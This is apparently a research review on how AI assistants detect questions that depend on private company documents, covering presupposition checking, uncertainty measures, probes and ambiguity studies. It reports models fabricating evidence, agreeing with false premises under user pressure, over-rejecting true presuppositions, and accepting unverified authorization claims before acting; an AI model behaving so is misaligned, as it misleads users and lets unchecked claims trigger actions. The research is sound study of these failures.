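Rewriting a question also helps only when the model can find the answer once the question is clear. The Tier 2 question could become "Under Halden's current handbook, how many working days does an employee have to file a Tier 2 exception?" The question is now complete, but a model without the handbook still can't answer it. A classifier of this kind can therefore help detect when a user hasn't named her company or country, but it may not flag a question that names the company and depends on a private document.

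### Ordinary words with a local meaning

The hardest questions to catch contain no cue. "Active customer", "incident" and "done" can have local definitions even though they look like plain English. One software team calls a feature done when the code passes its tests, and another only when customers can use it. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) argues that the entire practical content of "qualified opportunity", a common phrase in sales, is the firm's own definition. The paper doesn't measure this, but Wu and Xiao have tested something close to it.

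Researchers made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included invented words, common words with a new meaning, and common words with their usual meaning. Models then answered multiple-choice questions about the terms without seeing the definitions.

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6-astra, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
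| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worst on familiar words with new meanings, even though the invented words were rarer. This is probably because the models default to a familiar word's usual meaning but have to infer an invented word's meaning from context. In a separate test, GPT-6-astra followed new meanings stated in the prompt on 99.8% of 1,244 questions, so it can apply a local definition but often fails to detect that it needs one.

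The percentages aren't rates for real users, because a language model wrote the questions and the answer key, and the designers chose words that would mislead. The answer keys for these invented vocabularies held up fairly well. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 of them, and the models supported 18.

The pattern was weaker for slang from Reddit communities. GPT-6-astra missed 14.8% of questions about terms in a community's glossary and 14.3% of questions about other words. The model may have learned the slang in training, since Reddit is public. But this explanation is tentative because the Reddit answer keys were much less reliable.

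Having the model define the term before answering barely helps. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanation of each term first, its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.8%. The explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. With the actual definition, its accuracy was 96.6%.

Models can misjudge what a term covers even when the definition is published. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made an altered copy of each by deleting a qualifying phrase or swapping in similar words. They asked five models whether each version was correct, testing one model with and without extended reasoning. The models accepted between 16% (GPT-5.2 without reasoning) and 75% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the correct definitions. Most rejected at least 90%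 of the altered ones, but largely because they rejected nearly every definition.

The results on missing phrases are the most relevant to local definitions. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning still accepted the definition when those last four words were removed, and it mentioned the failure of the primary element in its explanation as though the words were there. Opus 4.6 did the same with another term. Overall, it caught 48% of the definitions that were missing a phrase and 83% of those with swapped words. An assistant that reads "active customer" may likewise fill in "who bought something in the past year" without noticing that this part came from general knowledge.

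There are reasons to be cautious about the acceptance figures. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt, and its template has a slot for the definition but none for the term. A model that saw only the definition would have had to guess what it defined, which could explain some of the rejections. OpenAI and Anthropic have also since released stronger models. The paper's advice to put the definitions of important terms in the prompt, including standard ones, still holds.

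An assistant without those definitions can consider what it has to do with a word to answer the question. If it has to count customers, work out a deadline or decide whether an event is an incident, somebody must have decided where the boundary lies. For example, "How many inactive customers do we have?" needs an exact boundary, but "How do companies win back inactive customers?" does not. This rule of thumb will miss some cases. How often to look words up anyway depends partly on the drawbacks of needless searches, as Wu and Xiao point out.

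### Five questions worked through

**"How many days do I have to file a Tier 2 exception?"** The numbered tier suggests that the deadline comes from a company's internal policy, and another company could set a different deadline. The employee hasn't named her company and the policy is unlikely to be public, so the assistant should conclude that it lacks the document.

In the question "What is our revenue per active customer?", the word "our" shows that the assistant needs company data. Suppose the user attaches a spreadsheet with $1.2 million in annual revenue and a list of customers with the dates of their last orders. "Active" is still undefined. The answer is $300 if the company counts all 4,000 customers who ordered in the past year, but $480 if it counts only the 2,500 who ordered in the past ninety days. The spreadsheet doesn't show which figure the finance team would report.

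**"Is this a reportable incident?"** The assistant can't tell what "this" refers to. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on helping conversational agents recover from errors, warns that a "this" or "that" with no clear antecedent can send an agent to the wrong service. The user can fix this by explaining that she left a work laptop on a train. But "reportable" depends on whose rule applies, and "incident" may have its own definition. Data protection law might not require a report if the laptop was encrypted, while her employer might want to hear about every lost device within the hour. The assistant can explain the law once it knows the country, but it needs the company's policy to tell her what her employer requires.

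**"What does Article 33 of the GDPR require?"** contains an acronym, a number and a capitalized ordinary word, but the assistant should simply answer it, because the GDPR is the European Union's data protection law and its text is public. Article 33 requires an organization that controls personal data to notify the supervisory authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Employees of two different companies would get the same answer. Under the *INCLUDE-2.0* instructions, the question would probably still count as region-conditional because breach rules differ between jurisdictions, but the user has said which rule she means, so asking her for a document would be over-asking.

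**"Which of Halden's five pillars covers supplier risk?"** A check for missing details might find nothing wrong with this question, because the user has named the company and the framework. If the assistant imagines an employee of another company asking about that company's pillars, it can see that each firm draws up its own list. Only Halden's framework document can settle the question, and the assistant doesn't have it. A model could easily answer "Governance" or "Resilience", since many companies have a pillar with such a name. It also can't tell from the question whether Halden has five pillars.

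## Checking what a question takes for granted

An employee who asks "Which of Halden's five pillars covers supplier risk?" assumes that Halden has pillars, that there are five, and that one covers supplier risk. An assistant could try to check these assumptions before answering. Researchers have built methods for this, mainly to catch questions that assume something false, such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" The pillars question is harder for these methods because the employee's assumptions are true, but the evidence for them is in a document the assistant can't see.

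### From "could not verify" to "false"

In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) studied real search questions that the paired Wikipedia page didn't answer. Systems at the time replied only that such a question was unanswerable. Two of the researchers read 100 of these questions and agreed that 30 contained a presupposition the page didn't support. In one, a user asked for the stock symbol of the candy company Mars, which has none because its shares don't trade publicly.

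They put another nine questions in a separate group because the system couldn't identify who or what the user meant, as in "what kind of vw jetta do i have". That question is closer to the Halden one. The person who typed it probably does own a Jetta, but Wikipedia has no record of which model it is.

Kim and colleagues proposed a reply that begins "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that", followed by the presupposition. They avoided calling the presupposition false because a fact missing from one page might appear elsewhere. Five raters compared replies to 100 questions and preferred this kind of explanation to just "unanswerable".

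*CREPE* (2022) changed the standard for judging presuppositions from one page to general knowledge. Its questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter contained a presupposition that was false by that standard. *CREPE* argues that a system can still answer such a question by pointing out and correcting the false presupposition.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes two datasets from 2023 that continued the work on false assumptions. (QA)² contains search-engine queries, some with false presuppositions and some without. For FalseQA, models were trained on both kinds of question, along with other ordinary questions so that they would keep their general ability to answer.

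Judging presuppositions by general knowledge makes sense for questions about linguists and lightbulbs, where somebody can look up the truth. But general knowledge doesn't include how many pillars Halden has, so the older wording, "could not verify", fits that question better.

### Running the standard method on the pillars question

Many later systems follow the three steps that Kim and colleagues laid out. Such a system lists the question's presuppositions, checks each against evidence, and then either corrects the user or answers.

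**Listing the presuppositions.** Kim and colleagues wrote rules that look for particular words and constructions, while newer systems ask a language model for the list. For the pillars question, the list might look like this:

| Wording | Presupposition |
|---|---|
| "Halden's … pillars" | Halden has pillars |
| "five" | There are exactly five |
| "Which of … covers" | At least one covers supplier risk |
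| "covers", in the singular | Only one does |

This step is fairly reliable. Of 162 presuppositions that the 2021 rules produced, 134 were valid. Some of the mistakes were harmless nonsense, such as inferring from "Bachelor's degree" that somebody called Bachelor has a degree.

Suppose the assistant has Halden's framework document, which lists five pillars and puts supplier risk under one called Continuity. Then all four presuppositions hold. If Halden had since merged two pillars, only the second presupposition would fail.

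Checking presuppositions was the hard step in 2021, even with the right page available. The best checker that Kim and colleagues built correctly labelled 79% of presuppositions as verifiable or not, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%.

With the original document, the assistant answers "Continuity", but with the revised one, it corrects the question by replying that the framework now has four pillars and that supplier risk comes under Continuity. The method works well here, and an assistant with good access to Halden's documents should use it.

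Without the document, the second step has no evidence. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the checker's prompt allows only the words "true" and "false", so the checker has to guess.

If the model guesses "false", the assistant corrects an employee who was right. If it guesses "true", the next prompt labels the question valid and instructs the model to answer directly. The model still has no information about which pillar covers supplier risk, so it has to make one up.

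The second failure would remain even if the checker were perfect. Suppose the employee pastes a slide that names the five pillars but doesn't explain what each one covers, and mentions that one of them deals with suppliers. The assistant now has good reason to accept all her presuppositions, but it still can't answer. The method proceeds to answering once it finds no false presuppositions, so it needs a separate check that the visible context contains the answer.

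### A third verdict

A checker for locally dependent questions needs three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The visible context or dependable public knowledge supports the presupposition | Look for the answer, and give it if it is there | "Supplier risk comes under Continuity." |
| False | The evidence contradicts the presupposition | Correct it, then answer what is left of the question | "The current framework has four pillars. Supplier risk comes under Continuity." |
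| Uncheckable | The evidence would be in a document the assistant can't see | Accept it for now, add nothing to it, and say what is missing | "I don't have Halden's framework. Could you paste the part that describes the pillars?" |

An assistant that treats a claim it can't check as false will give replies such as "Halden doesn't appear to have a five-pillar framework." The employee who asked may have attended training on that framework last week. She will reasonably conclude that the assistant is ignorant and overconfident, and she may ignore it when it corrects a real mistake. A new employee might believe the assistant instead.

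If the assistant treats a premise it can't check as true, it is likely to name a pillar. As with the Tier 2 deadline, it can take the employee's word for the premise, but the premise doesn't contain the missing detail. The example reply in the last row accepts the premise and leaves that detail blank.

The assistant should judge each presupposition separately. Suppose the employee asks, "Since the GDPR gives us 24 hours to report a breach, who on our response team files the report?" The assistant cannot check whether Halden has a response team, but it can correct the 24-hour figure from public knowledge, because the GDPR's limit is 72 hours. It should add that Halden may have set a shorter deadline of its own, which could be where she got the figure. Methods from the false-presupposition research apply directly to the public part of a question like this.

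Whether to label an assumption "false" or "uncheckable" depends on how to interpret what a document leaves out. Kim and colleagues point out that documents rarely state negative facts. Halden's travel policy, for example, won't contain the sentence "This policy does not expire." An assistant can treat the missing end date as evidence that the policy doesn't expire if it has the whole policy, but not if it has only the page about taxis. A checker should therefore treat an omission as evidence only when it has the text in which the fact would appear.

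Accepting a presupposition for now is less appropriate when it leads to an action. An employee might write, "My manager has already approved the exception, so please file it." The assistant can't check this claim either, but accepting it would mean filing the exception. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than another of its models, Claude Opus 5. An assistant that can file forms should confirm an approval through whatever system records it, even if it takes the employee's word about the number of pillars.

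### Checkers that reject what they can't prove

Wang and colleagues tested whether methods for catching false presuppositions make models worse at handling normal questions. They used four datasets: CREPE, (QA)², Cancer-Myth (questions about cancer), and Syn-QA², which swaps names in facts from a public database to produce questions like "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" The methods ranged from adding one instruction to the prompt to using the full extract-and-check procedure and further training.

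A language model graded the responses from 1 to 5. A response to a question with a false presupposition earned a 5 if it identified and corrected the presupposition. A response to a normal question earned a 5 if it answered without needlessly doubting the premise.

In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false assumptions did worse on normal ones. Just asking the model to answer gave the best results on normal questions but did especially badly on questions with false assumptions, because the model rarely pointed out a problem. Asking first whether the question contained a false assumption had roughly the opposite effect.

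To find the cause, the researchers gave the checking step presuppositions that people had written or verified, so mistakes in listing presuppositions couldn't affect the results. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model.

| Checker and its evidence | Syn-QA²: false rejected | Syn-QA²: true accepted | Cancer-Myth: false rejected | Cancer-Myth: true accepted |
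|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all collected passages | 95.0% | 66.0% | 98.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no passages | 92.3% | 26.0% | 96.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all collected passages | 97.3% | 9.3% | 100% | 6.9% |

The high scores on false presuppositions are less impressive than they look because the same checkers also rejected many true ones. On the cancer questions, Gemini with web search rejected more than two thirds of the true presuppositions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't prove, which amounts to treating "uncheckable" as "false".

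This problem gets worse when a question has several presuppositions, because rejecting any one of them triggers a correction. Suppose a checker accepts each true presupposition 76% of the time, as Gemini did on Syn-QA² with web search, and its mistakes are independent. It would accept all four presuppositions of the pillars question only about a third of the time.

Extra passages didn't reliably help. Giving Gemini every passage the researchers had collected made it less likely to accept true presuppositions on both datasets. A Halden assistant that retrieves many loosely related pages could have the same problem and become more confident that the pillars don't exist because none of the pages mention them.

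To estimate how this trade-off would affect overall performance in practice, Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions from logs of real chatbot use and judged that about 13% had a false presupposition. With that mix, a method has to gain nearly seven points on false-presupposition questions for each point it loses on normal ones to break even. None of the methods did better overall than just asking the model to answer. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be as high as 20%, but a method would still have to gain four points for each one lost.

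They contrast their 13% with Kim and colleagues' 21%, but the 21% is a share of unanswerable questions only. Those made up about half of that dataset, so the share of all questions was nearer 11%, and the two estimates roughly agree. Nobody seems to have measured how often questions contain private presuppositions that are true. For an assistant used inside a company, it could be most of the time.

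This is the most relevant finding for the Halden assistant, where the problem is probably worse. The true presuppositions in these tests concerned public facts, so a better model with better search could learn to accept more of them. Gemini 3 Flash is no longer Google's newest model, and its successors may already do so. But a better model and better search still wouldn't let a checker outside the company confirm Halden's pillars.

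The grading, however, covers only half of what Halden needs. On a normal question, the judge gives full marks to any direct answer that doesn't doubt the premise. "Supplier risk comes under Governance" would earn a 5 whether or not it was true. "I can't confirm that without the framework" would probably earn a 3, the score for asking for unnecessary verification. A developer who trained an assistant to do well on this score would get one that never insulted employees by doubting their premises, but that regularly made up pillars.

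### Firmer wording brings more agreement

The employee's phrasing can also affect whether a model questions her premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The neutral version asked whether this was true. The mild version mentioned it as something the user had heard, and the third described it as widely accepted and asked for evidence. The fourth asked for an article or report confirming it, and the fifth demanded one.

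A language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one. The results are for three models with reasoning switched on, meaning that they worked through the problem in writing before responding.

| Model and type of claim | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Writing request | Writing demand |
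|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, false | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, false | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, true | 80.3% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, true | 68.6% | 76.9% | 78.2% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, true | 63.8% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 81.2% |

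Between the neutral and mild versions, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell about ten points on false claims and rose about eleven on true ones, while its accuracy over all claims barely changed, from 70.6% to 70.7%. The user's hint of belief made the model more agreeable but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The steep drops on the right of the table are harder to interpret because those requests also change the task from answering a question to writing something one-sided.

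A model should give little weight to a user's confidence in a claim about the Nile, but an employee's confidence that her company has five pillars is much better evidence. The same tendency to agree would therefore often help at Halden, as long as the model agreed only with the premise. The study used only claims about public facts, so it can't show whether a model that accepts a private premise then invents the details.

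In one part of the study, the researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. About 12% of these contained fabricated evidence, almost always in response to the two kinds of writing request. An employee who types "Write a slide on how our third pillar covers supplier risk" is making that kind of request, so an assistant may be more likely to make things up than if she had asked a plain question.

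Reasoning helped a little, raising overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. It also made them less likely to stay neutral. On claims with mixed evidence, where neutral was the right response, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 25.7% to 7.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18.5% to 5.0%. The two Qwen models improved by about two points, but only to 9% or less. This is a worrying sign for presuppositions a model can't check, though only a hint, because mixed evidence isn't the same as missing evidence.

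In 57% of the 240 failures, the model's written reasoning expressed uncertainty, but the model then supported the claim anyway. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Asking about a premise directly and indirectly

A model may go along with a false premise because it has the fact wrong, or because it fails to object to a premise it would reject if asked directly. Anthropic tried to separate these cases in its June 2026 card by asking about each false premise directly ("Does X exist?") and through a question that assumes it ("How is X usually applied?"). A model gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times.

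A model that accepts the premise both when asked about it directly and when a question assumes it probably has the fact wrong, and better knowledge would help. If it says no to the direct question but then explains how X is usually applied, it seems to know the fact but not use it when the user takes the premise for granted. Anthropic regards this as dishonest because the model is accepting something it knows to be false. Opus 4.8 scored highest and Mythos 5 came second, ahead of Mythos Preview and two older Opus models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary, reports that Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on an earlier round of false-premise tests and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%.

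A "no" to the direct question is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. The checkers that Wang and colleagues tested said "false" to many true presuppositions, so a model might reject X only because X is unfamiliar. Its two answers would still be inconsistent, but that wouldn't mean it had failed to use knowledge it had. Adding true premises that are just as obscure would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model with real knowledge should accept them.

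The pair of questions is still useful for private premises, but the right answers are different. Asked "Does Halden have five pillars?", an assistant without the framework should reply that it can't tell. When the employee asks which of the five covers supplier risk, it should take her word that there are five and ask for the document. An assistant is inconsistent if it admits in the first case that it knows nothing about Halden's framework but says in the second that supplier risk comes under Governance. An assistant that denied in both cases that the pillars exist would be consistent but wrong.

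## What a model's own confidence does and does not reveal

An assistant that has never seen Halden's framework and replies "Governance" is guessing. Measuring a model's confidence catches guesses about public facts fairly well, but it may miss guesses about local rules, because a model can be very confident about common practice when it has no information about the rule that applies.

### Ways to measure confidence

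The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model, either how sure it is of an answer or, beforehand, whether it can answer correctly. In the second case, the developer records the probability the model gives to "yes", which researchers call P(IK), for "I know". Models tend to be overconfident. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models whether they were sure they knew a particular film or basketball player. The models favoured "yes" even when they had answered every test question about that name incorrectly.

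A developer can also look at the probability the model assigned to each token, a short piece of text that the model writes one at a time. These probabilities can be high even when the answer is a guess. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, and assigned that token a very high probability. When the model answered the same question five separate times, it gave D, A, B, D and C.

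Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement. The developer collects several samples (separate answers to the same question), groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each group's share of the samples. The result is 0 bits if all the samples agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The five multiple-choice samples form groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 1.92 bits.

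The last method is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict something, such as whether the answer will be wrong. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it can't use a probe.

### When nine samples in ten agree

Suppose Halden's IT department samples ten answers to the Tier 2 question. Nine are "thirty days" and one is "fifteen days". The semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, which is low, so an assistant that abstains only when the entropy is high would tell the employee she has thirty days.

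The samples agree because they reflect what the model learned about common practice, so they would agree just as well if Halden's deadline were ten working days or ninety. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would only measure the model's expectation more precisely. Consulting other models may not help much either. *CLAIM* (2026) uses disagreement between several models to decide when to ask the user a question, but models trained on similar public text will probably all produce the same answer, thirty.

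Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured a similar effect on public questions. They took 539 questions with one right answer each and wrote a second version of each that lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 measures of confidence on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored each measure on how well it ranked good responses above bad ones. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For the incomplete questions, only a request for clarification counted as good.

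On the complete questions alone, semantic entropy scored 0.59 and stated confidence 0.61. With the incomplete questions mixed in, they fell to 0.44 and 0.42. The models usually interpreted an incomplete question the same way each time, so their samples agreed. Gemma 3 12B even looked less uncertain about incomplete questions than about complete ones it got wrong. Stated confidence was more reliable in some models than in others, and for two of the five it was the best measure on the mixed set. None of the five was a reasoning model, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

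Samples can also disagree when the model doesn't need a local document. If a user asks for an example of a desert animal, the samples may name a camel, a scorpion and a fennec fox, all correct. Semantic entropy would be high, as it would for a request to help word an exception. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that confidence measures, even in combination, don't separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge, and that a classifier trained to detect ambiguity added information they lacked.

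### Varying the handbook instead of the sample

The answer to the Tier 2 question is uncertain because handbooks differ. The assistant can test for this by imagining several employers' handbooks, answering the question under each, and measuring how much the answers differ.

This adapts a method from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?" A model could know every president in the world and still be unable to answer. Their system generates several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and collects the model's answers under each. It then splits the total uncertainty in two:

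H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + E[H(Y|X, C)]

Here X is the question, C is a clarification and Y is the answer. The left-hand term is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. The I term measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another, which is uncertainty about the question. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the model has a clarification, which Hou and colleagues treat roughly as uncertainty about the answer.

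Suppose the model writes five short extracts from imaginary handbooks. Two allow thirty days for a Tier 2 exception, and the others allow ten working days, fifteen days and sixty days. The model then answers the employee's question ten times with each extract in its context. With four of the extracts, it gives the stated deadline every time. The sixty-day extract is badly worded, and with that one the model answers "sixty" five times and "thirty" five times.

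Of the 50 answers, 25 are thirty days, 10 are ten working days, 10 are fifteen days and 5 are sixty days. Their entropy is 1.76 bits. The answers from the badly worded extract have an entropy of 1 bit and those from each of the other four have none, for an average of 0.20 bits. The remaining 1.56 bits come from differences between the handbooks.

The table includes two more questions for comparison. The model's answers to the PDF question split evenly between two years, whichever extract it is given. Its answer to the GDPR question is always 72.

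| Question | Ten ordinary samples | Between handbooks | Within a handbook | What the assistant lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many days do I have to file a Tier 2 exception?" | 0.47 bits | 1.56 bits | 0.20 bits | Halden's policy |
| "What year did the current edition of the PDF standard come out?" | 1.00 bit | 0 bits | 1.00 bit | A public fact it can search for |
| "How many hours does Article 33 of the GDPR allow for notifying the authority of a breach?" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Nothing |

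Ordinary sampling makes the PDF question look riskier than the Tier 2 question. Varying the imaginary handbook extracts shows that the Tier 2 question needs a document from the user and the PDF question needs a web search. The assistant should discard the extracts afterward, because the deadlines in them are not evidence of Halden's actual deadline.

Hou and colleagues tested their method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators have marked as ambiguous or clear. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.55 and their method scored 0.72, which rose to 0.90 when people wrote the clarifications instead of GPT-4.

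Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in imagining the right alternatives. This will be hard at Halden too, because all five imaginary handbooks may give thirty days. The developer could tell the model to make the handbooks differ, but it might then invent differences where none exist, such as a handbook that changes the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. Before relying on the method, a developer should test it on questions whose answers no employer can change.

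Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, vary the user's intention instead. Their system writes a clarifying question, simulates ten replies from the user, groups the replies by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. In one example, the question is how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Four fifths of the simulated users meant awards she won and one fifth meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Weighting the readings this way helps an assistant avoid pointless questions. Zhang and Choi point out, for example, that somebody who says "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia.

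The method was designed to predict when clarification would improve the final answer, which is closer to what an assistant needs to know than whether a question is ambiguous. This was hard to predict. The method had the best AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. The models were from 2023 or earlier. At Halden, the method also depends on which clarifying question the system writes. Simulated employees would give many different answers to "Which company do you work for?", but a simulated user who knows more than the real one might confidently answer "Do you mean calendar days or working days?" all ten times.

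Comparing answers has another weakness, which *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls suppression. A model that doesn't know the answer under some clarifications may give the same educated guess under all of them, so the score doesn't reflect the ambiguity. For example, if the imaginary extracts identified the employer only as a bank, a hospital or a shipping company, the model might answer "thirty days" for all three. Each extract therefore has to state a rule.

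Nahum and colleagues propose measuring the spread of the interpretations instead of the spread of the answers. They prove that the two measures are equal when each interpretation leads to exactly one answer and no two interpretations share an answer. Across three benchmarks, their method had an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for comparing answers. The gain is small, but their method also generated 4 to 26 times less text.

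The drawback is that interpretations can differ without affecting the answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same building whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. If so, an assistant doesn't need to ask which the user meant. For Halden, a sensible compromise is to compare only the part of each imaginary handbook that answers the question. All of these experiments used public material, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for private rules.

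### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Probes might avoid the need to imagine anything, if a model's activations already show that it shouldn't answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner argues that a single confidence score mixes up two axes, whether an answer is correct and whether the question can be answered at all.

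Much of the evidence comes from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Confidence in the answer, measured from token probabilities, separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84). It was poor at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which probes did almost perfectly.

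Wagner also ran the same signals on CREPE, the Reddit questions with and without false presuppositions. The table shows the range of scores across the five models for detecting unanswerable questions in SelfAware and false presuppositions in CREPE.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| The words of the question, without any language model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
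| Probes | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

The SelfAware result is much less impressive than it looks, because a simple classifier that used only which words a question contained scored 0.87. Philosophical questions use different words from factual ones. On CREPE, both kinds of question come from the same forum, so the words do little to distinguish them. The probes do much worse there, though they still beat every other signal. Probes trained on SelfAware scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on CREPE, so they had learned something more general than one benchmark's vocabulary.

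Wagner then used a probe to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should look for false assumptions. When prompted to look for them in every question, the model challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions but also 57% of the sound ones. When it received that prompt only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. The test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, so the share of challenges that were justified rose from about 56% to 75%, which is well short of the rough tripling in precision that Wagner describes.

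An assistant can also combine both axes, answering only if the question looks answerable and the answer looks correct. Wagner set limits on how many unanswerable questions and wrong answers could get through. Within those limits, Llama 3.1 8B gave 12 of its correct answers (75%) under the combined rule and 5 (31%) with confidence alone, but the test set contained only 16 correct answers.

The Tier 2 question would probably pass both of Wagner's tests. It has a definite answer, so it is answerable in SelfAware's sense. Its presuppositions are true, so even a perfect detector of false presuppositions would accept it. The model may also be confident in "thirty days". A probe for Halden would instead have to learn to detect whether a question can be answered from the visible context.

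### Models that recognize ambiguity but don't ask

Even a reliable signal is useless if the model doesn't act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. Each model had to answer the question in one condition and judge whether it was ambiguous in the other.

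The table gives results for five models without any retrieved text. Most of them recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but when they had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than 5% of those questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
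| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognize the ambiguity but don't show it, and they suggest that training has rewarded direct answers. If so, much of the problem is that models fail to act on gaps they recognize. A developer could then improve an assistant without giving it new knowledge, by adding a separate step in which the model judges the question before answering.

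This conclusion is less certain because, as the middle column shows, six of the ten models also classified more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged about 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions and about 263 of the 425 clear ones, so an assistant that asked whenever GPT-4o flagged a question would ask far too often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so on 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more than on the ambiguous ones. These models were therefore weak both at recognizing ambiguity and at acting on it, though the instruction to answer each question may have discouraged them from asking.

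The models asked for clarification even less often when given retrieved passages. With Wikipedia text in context, the rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the passages may have made the intended meaning clearer, but the models also became less likely to ask about questions that stayed ambiguous. A Halden assistant that retrieves three pages about exceptions, none of which gives the deadline, might likewise be more likely to answer.

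*Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* offers some evidence of the same gap inside a model, finding that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question is answerable separately from its tendency to abstain.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Research on how models work internally offers one explanation of why they decline some questions and guess at others. Ferrando and colleagues showed Gemma 2 the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and analyzed its activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. Some features responded almost only to names the model could give correct facts about, and others almost only to names it couldn't. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name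 feature.

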